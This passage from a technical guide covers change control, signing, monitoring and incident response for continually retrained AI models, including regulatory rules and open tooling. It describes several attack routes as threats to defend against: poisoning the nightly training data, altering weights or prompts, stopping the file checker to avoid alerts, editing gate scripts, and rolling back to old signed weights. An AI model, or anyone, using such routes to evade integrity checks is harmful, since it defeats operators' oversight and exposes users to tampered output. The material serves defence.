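Regulators have turned this idea into formal procedures. In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), such a plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans.
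2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one, but must still validate them under the protocol. The FDA reissued the nonbinding guidance in August 2025.

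The agency recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific modifications, each with its own performance requirements (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). According to Healthcare Dive, changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A plan that allowed "any retraining on user data" would be too open-ended to meet the first condition. It would also be a poor plan for the example model, because it would permit both the update that users need and one that makes the model sycophantic.

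The EU AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit assessment. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its 2024 wording, limits "substantial modification" to changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for a new assessment when a change may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or when the system's intended purpose changes.

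Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer continues to use the system. For systems that keep learning, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for permitted changes, while the EU's AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems, including those for hiring, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. These providers decide which changes are permitted and whether they are safe, and an outsider might not examine that judgement until something has gone wrong.

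The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit on how much a model may change. In June 2026, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE.

### When the EU rules apply

The EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in the summer of 2026. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. It sets these dates:

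| Systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment rewrites Article 43(3) but leaves the rule on substantial modification in Article 43(4) unchanged. Article 43 is in a section of the Act that isn't listed in the delay, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The article has little practical effect yet, because the requirements that a conformity assessment checks don't apply until the later dates.

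Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems released before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private company that releases a hiring model in 2026 and retrains it every night therefore has a strong reason to describe each update as minor. Signed records of every update would help a regulator check that description.

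### One update checked against a plan

Suppose the operator uses the example model to summarise job applications for recruiters in the EU, and the later dates have passed. On day 0, the assessors approve a plan with the ranges below. On day 52, an engineer adds recruiters' thumbs-up ratings of summaries to the nightly training as a new signal.

| Condition | Approved range | Day 52 update | Inside the range? |
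|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarising job applications for recruiters | The same | Yes |
| Training documents | Three listed sources | The same three | Yes |
| Training signal | Ratings by trained reviewers | Reviewers' and recruiters' ratings | No |
| Weight change in one night | At most 1 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Distance from day 0 | At most 9 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Accuracy compared with day 0 | At most 1 point lower | 0.3 points lower | Yes |
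| Accuracy gap between groups of applicants | At most 2 points | 1.1 points | Yes |

The update passes every numerical test but falls outside the approved range because the plan doesn't mention recruiters' ratings. The exception for systems that keep learning therefore doesn't cover it. To decide whether the update is a substantial modification, the provider still has to judge whether it affects compliance or the system's purpose. It could well affect compliance, because recruiters may prefer summaries that confirm their first impression of an applicant, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to write such summaries.

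The signing service can enforce the plan if the nightly record lists the training signals. It would not sign the day 52 update, so the servers would keep the day 51 model. The operator could then repeat the night's training without the recruiters' ratings and deploy the result after the usual tests. If the operator wants to use the ratings later, it can include them in the next assessment, with a test for whether the summaries become biased towards the recruiters' opinions.

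## Assembling the tools, testing them and recovering from an alert

No open project covers all of these checks, so an operator has to combine separate programs. The table lists one option for each function.

| Function | Open implementation | Maturity in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Sigstore's model-signing | Alpha | Rules on who may sign what |
| Log monitor | Sigstore's rekor-monitor | Close to production use | Comparison with the training schedule |
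| Registry, which stores models under their digests | Harbor, a container registry | Established for software, newer for models | A list of the models that are running |
| Admission gate | Sigstore's model validation add-on for Kubernetes | Alpha | Checks on versions and provenance records |
| File checker | model-signing's verify command | Alpha | A schedule, alerts and a separate machine |
| Attestation verifier | Trustee, from the Confidential Containers project | In active development | A reference value for each night's weights |
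| Output tester | The test code of Gao and colleagues | Research code | Limits that keep daily false alarms rare |
| Alert store | OpenSearch, a general log database | Established | Links between alerts, digests and approvals |

In May 2026, the latest version of the signer was still the alpha that Sigstore released in October 2025. Red Hat sells a supported package of Sigstore's programs, and in June 2026 *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026) announced the signer's general release in version 1.4 of that package. The "general release" label probably reflects Red Hat's support more than a change in the code, since Sigstore publishes the same program as an alpha.

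The log monitor is further along. Trail of Bits was preparing it for production in December 2025, with support for the new version of the public log. Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 list log monitoring as a finished feature. Model signing was then a technology preview, which the company does not recommend for production.

The gap in the registry matters most during an incident, when staff need to know where a bad model is running. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, a chapter of an AI security standard from the non-profit OWASP, requires a registry that inventories every deployed model artifact.

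### Admitting signed models in Kubernetes

Many companies run their servers on Kubernetes, a system that starts programs on a group of machines in units called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that checks a model's signature before its server starts:

1. Staff write a short policy that names the model's folder, its signature file and the expected signer.
2. They label every pod that needs the check.
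3. When Kubernetes creates a labelled pod, the add-on inserts a small program that runs before the server.
4. This program verifies the signature and the files. If verification fails, the server does not start.

A pod without the label starts unchecked, so the cluster needs another rule that blocks unlabelled model servers. The add-on checks the files only when the pod starts, and supports only one policy per namespace (a separate area of the cluster).

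Sigstore's sample policy specifies one signer and one signature file, but the example model's nightly update has two signatures. The add-on also doesn't check version numbers, so it would accept a rollback to the day 12 weights. The operator has to check the second signature and the version number separately.

Sigstore called the add-on an early proof of concept when announcing it in June 2025. In March 2026, Red Hat released it as a technology preview for six versions of OpenShift, its edition of Kubernetes (*RHSA-2026:4276*, 2026), and still listed it as a preview in May (*Chapter 2. Technology previews*). The June announcement covers only the command-line signer.

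Sigstore plans to let Kubernetes reject a pod before creating it, using the signed manifest of a model stored as a container image. The signer can already verify such a manifest without downloading the model, according to its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. This saves time, but the program that later downloads the files must still compare them with the manifest.

### The promotion gate

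*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a broader check called a promotion gate, which every artifact must pass before entering a training, fine-tuning or deployment environment.

The gate works with two sets of signed claims, each bound to the artifact's digest. The training claims cover data, code, libraries, settings, hardware and the details of the run. The release claims give the artifact's identity, its file format, any code inside it, the results of scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as network access. The gate then proceeds as follows:

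1. It checks the format of the claims and files, and enforces rules against formats that can run code while loading.
2. It verifies any signatures and provenance statements.
3. It scans the packages and files for malicious code.
4. For high-risk artifacts, it can also use reports from security tools that watched the artifact run.

The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and writes a machine-readable record of the decision. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed provenance always exists, so the gate quarantines an artifact when the evidence is insufficient. In their example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is stored in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records the missing claims, the scan findings and possible remedies, such as converting the file to a safe format. If the checkpoint then tries to contact an outside server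 during a trial load in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it.

This four-page position paper has no experimental results. Its evaluation plan covers three scenarios: a compromised software package, malicious files from a public model hub, and models with backdoors. Coverage would be the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the planned count of false alarms on clean artifacts is just as important.

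Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need other tests. The example model's job trained the day 41 update on 300 poisoned documents. That update would probably pass the gate because it has genuine signatures, a safe format and no malicious code.

### One update through the assembled system

On day 60, the example update could move through the system like this:

| Time | Step | If it fails |
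|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The collection program closes the dataset and logs its digest | Training does not start |
| 1:05 | The training job runs for 90 minutes, then signs the weights and the delta record | The day 59 model stays in service |
| 2:40 | A separate machine runs the regression suite, and the second signing service checks the policy and signs | Two people review the update |
| 3:10 | The registry stores the model, and the log monitor matches the new log entries with the schedule | Staff investigate the signing identity |
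| 3:15 | The promotion gate checks both signatures, the version number, the record and the scan | The gate quarantines the update |
| 3:20 | Kubernetes starts the first servers, and the attestation verifier checks their evidence | The gateway sends them no requests |
| 3:25 | The update reaches 1% of users, then 10% two hours later and everyone after another six | The system returns users to the day 59 model |

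File checks and output tests continue for the rest of the day. Each program sends its result and the model's digest to the alert store, which should also raise an alert when an expected result doesn't arrive. Otherwise an intruder could avoid detection by stopping the file checker.

The operator has to write the scripts that connect these programs. Someone who can edit those scripts may be able to change a "block" to an "allow" without forging a signature, so the deployment manifest should cover them too.

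### Testing with seeded changes

The operator can test the assembled system by deliberately making unauthorised changes and measuring how many it detects and how quickly.

| Seeded change | Tool that should react | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flip one bit in a weight file | File checker | 30 minutes on average, with hourly checks |
| Add a harmless sentence to the system prompt | File checker | 30 seconds on average, with checks every minute |
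| Remove a dataset from a provenance record and sign it again | Log monitor | 30 minutes on average, with hourly scans |
| Sign a harmless file as the nightly job at 3 p.m. | Log monitor | Up to an hour |
| Restore the day 12 weights with their signature | Admission gate | None, since the server should refuse to start |

The tester should change weights and prompts only on a server that receives copies of real requests and whose answers don't reach users or the training data. Test signatures need a private log or a clear note in the test plan, because entries in a public log are permanent.

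Before the exercise, two managers should sign the plan and log its digest without telling the people who respond to alerts. The secrecy keeps the test realistic, and the signed record stops an intruder from passing off a real change as a drill.

If the system detects each change independently with probability p, it detects all n changes with probability pⁿ. For thirty detections in thirty trials, the lower limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which this probability is 5%:

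p³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

The operator can therefore claim to detect at least about 90% of changes of the kinds it seeded. With one miss in thirty, that limit falls to about 85%. Claiming at least 95% requires 59 detections without a miss, and claiming at least 99% requires 299.

These limits apply to the mix of changes in the test. If the thirty trials consist of six of each kind in the table, detecting all six of one kind supports a lower limit of only about 61% on the detection rate for that kind. The test also doesn't measure detection of kinds that nobody seeded, such as a change made only in memory.

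Flipping a bit in the same file at the same hour thirty times would be a poor test, because a hash function will detect the change every time. Real failures are more likely to come from a folder missing from the manifest, a check that has stopped running, or alerts that go to a former employee. The tester should therefore vary the server, file, time of day and staff on duty.

For each trial, the tester records when the change happened, when the alert arrived, when somebody read it and when the server stopped answering. If the alert takes 31 minutes and nobody reads it for five hours, more frequent hashing won't help much. After thirty trials, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 90% of later delays under the same conditions will be no longer than the longest one recorded.

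### Campbell's maturity score

*AI Supply Chain Security* turns an organisation's controls into a score. Campbell rates four dimensions from 0 to 1, each as a weighted sum of its indicators:

D = w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + … + wₙiₙ

Here i is the value of an indicator, such as the share of artifacts with a verified record, and w is its weight. The weights in each dimension add up to 1. An organisation reaches a level only if all four scores meet that level's thresholds.

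| | Provenance | Cryptography | Attestation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Level 3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Level 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Level 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Campbell's example | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The example organisation averages 0.92 and is at Level 4. Only its provenance score meets the threshold for Level 5, and attestation, at 0.88, is furthest below it. Using the lowest score instead of the average makes sense because excellent provenance records don't compensate for a server that nobody checks.

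Drift detection belongs to the governance dimension, which has four indicators:

| Indicator | Weight |
|---|---|
| Access decisions use a trust score for each model | 0.30 |
| Every update after deployment goes through verification | 0.20 |
| Policy blocks unverified models from outside | 0.20 |
| Automated provenance drift detection | 0.30 |

An organisation without drift detection can score at most 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.70, which just meets the threshold for Level 3. Campbell describes drift detection as one of the features that separate Level 5 from Level 4, but under his formula an organisation needs at least half the available score for drift detection to reach Level 4.

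The cryptography score contradicts the level descriptions more seriously. At Level 3, Campbell expects organisations to sign every artifact with classical methods, such as elliptic-curve signatures. But post-quantum and hybrid signatures account for 0.60 of the cryptography score, so an organisation with only classical signatures gets at most 0.40 and stays at Level 2. At Level 5, he recommends post-quantum signatures alone for operational artifacts. An organisation that follows this advice loses the 0.20 for hybrid signatures and scores at most 0.80, which puts it at Level 3.

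Nobody has validated the weights or thresholds. Campbell plans to have practitioners from defence, healthcare and regulated industries assess them over several rounds. For now, the individual scores are more useful than the level, because they show an operator where its controls are weakest.

The drift indicator also measures only whether an organisation has detection tools, so a checker that never raises an alert scores the same as one that works. An operator could instead use the lower limit from its seeded tests as the indicator's score. With 0.90 for drift detection and full marks on the other three indicators, the governance score would be 0.97.

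### RAND's Security Level 3

Many of the controls that make tampering harder come from work on theft. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack methods that are highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders, and RAND expects that organisations can introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months. SL3 comes from an earlier five-level scale for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that worked on the scale with RAND, reports 38 attack methods.

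Controls that limit access help against both theft and tampering. In a separate guide, RAND says that storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices reduces the risk of both. Other controls help mainly against theft. A limit on outgoing traffic can stop someone from copying 14 GB of weights out of a data centre, but it does not stop an intruder from altering the system prompt by sending in a few hundred bytes. An operator at Security Level 3 should therefore have fewer intruders, but still needs signed baselines, file checks and a log monitor to detect those who get in.

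### Responding to an alert

Suppose the file checker reports at 3:40 p.m. on day 60 that the weights on one server don't match the manifest. The gateway should immediately send users to servers that passed their checks, because this does little harm even if the alert is false.

To confirm the alert, staff hash the file again on a separate machine and look for a signed approval of the new digest. They also check the other servers, since a single altered chunk on one server may be a disk fault. The operator should set a time limit in advance, such as 15 minutes, after which staff treat an unexplained mismatch as an attack.

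Staff should keep the suspect server running but disconnected from the network, because a restart erases any evidence in memory. They should then copy the memory, weights, prompts, settings, provenance records and access logs, hash each copy and record the digests. The attestations must come from the operator's own archive, since Sigstore's public log no longer stores them.

The safest version to restore is one from before the earliest possible intrusion. This may be much older than the latest version with a valid signature. If the intruder has controlled the nightly job since day 41, the models from days 41 to 60 all have valid signatures. If nobody can date the intrusion, the operator should restore the day 0 version or take the model out of service. As with any rollback, the restored model needs a new version number.

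### Revoking keys

How the operator revokes a stolen signing key depends on the kind of key:

| What the intruder used | Response |
|---|---|
| A key stored in a file | Tell every verifier to reject it, and sign the trustworthy models again with a new key |
| A hardware device | Remove the intruder's access, change the PIN and replace the key |
| A company certificate | Revoke it and confirm that verifiers check for revocation |
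| A login identity with short-lived keys | Recover the account or workflow, and reject its signatures from the suspected period |

Short-lived certificates have usually expired by the time anyone investigates, so revoking them achieves nothing. The verifier instead needs a rule such as "reject everything this identity signed after 2 p.m. on day 41", based on timestamps from a service outside the intruder's control. Someone who steals a long-lived key can put any date on a new signature, so the operator should trust only signatures that an independent log or timestamp service recorded before the theft.

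Investigators must also find everything else that the stolen identity signed. NVIDIA notes that the second version of Sigstore's public log has no search index, so users must read through the log's data themselves. Investigators can avoid this work during an incident if a monitor has been saving the operator's entries since day 0.

Replacing keys can break verification. In Red Hat's version 1.3.2, replacing the timestamp service's certificates can cause Cosign, Sigstore's program for signing container images, to fail when it checks signed timestamps. Red Hat lists no workaround. Restoring the signing service on a new cluster also halts some of its components until staff regenerate other certificates. Operators should rehearse both tasks on a spare system before an attack.

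### Finding the affected answers

The affected period runs from the earliest possible change to the moment the server stopped answering. In the staged release described earlier, 1% of users sent 20,000 requests in two hours, so all users would send about a million an hour. A change that reached every server would affect about half a million answers in 30 minutes and more than a billion in 45 days.

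Staff can narrow down which answers were affected if the log of each answer includes the server and the model's digest. If the change affected one server in 20 for half an hour, they have about 25,000 answers to examine. They can rank each one against fresh answers from the restored model, as in the rank-based output tests. Answers about medicine, money or software deserve attention first, because users may already have acted on them.

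The bad model's output may also have entered other parts of the system. An agent may have saved the model's false statements in memory, and the nightly job may have trained on conversations with it. Unless staff remove this material, the next nightly job could train the restored model on it.

### Removing one bad update

Suppose staff discover on day 60 that the day 41 update included the 300 poisoned documents. They can't repair the current model by subtracting that update, because every later update started from weights that it had changed:

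Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + U(Wₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Here U is the change that training makes, given the previous weights Wₜ₋₁ and the night's data Dₜ.

A model with a single weight shows the problem. Each night, training moves the weight halfway towards a target set by the data. The weight is 0 on day 40.

- On day 41, the poisoned data sets a target of 8, so the weight rises by 4, to 4.
- On day 42, clean data sets a target of 1, so the weight falls by 1.5, to 2.5.
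- Subtracting the day 41 change of 4 gives −1.5.
- Training the day 40 model on the day 42 data gives 0.5.

The day 42 change was large because training was partly undoing the poison. Without the poison, the same data would have moved the weight in the opposite direction. In a real model, nobody can predict what subtracting the update would do to billions of weights. If the operator stores deltas as differences between bits, removing one from the middle of the sequence usually produces meaningless numbers.

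The signed records form a chain too, so revoking the record for day 41 invalidates all 20 models from day 41 to day 60, even though the data for the last 19 may have been clean.

To recover, the operator returns to the day 40 model, cleans the data and repeats the 20 training runs in order, which takes 30 hours at 90 minutes each. A single run on all the clean data would be faster, but the approved process doesn't cover it, so it would need its own approval and tests.

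This plan works only if the operator still has the day 40 model. If it kept full copies of only the last seven versions, all seven would contain the poisoned update. The newest clean copy might then be the day 0 baseline, and the operator would have to repeat 60 runs. With weekly copies from days 7, 14 and so on, it could restart from day 35 and repeat 25 runs. If it kept every bitwise delta, it could work backwards from day 60 to recover the day 40 model exactly.

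Nightly adapters are easier to remove if the operator starts training each one from the unchanged base model, because deleting one leaves the others intact. If each adapter starts from the previous night's, the operator has the same problem as with full updates.

The bad records should stay in the archive, marked as revoked, so that investigators can still see what happened. The operator has to send the rebuilt model to the servers as a complete signed model with a new version number, because the servers hold the day 60 model and would reject a delta with a different parent. Nightly deltas can then continue from the new version. The rebuilt model also has to pass the regression suite and go through a staged release before it replaces the day 40 model in service.
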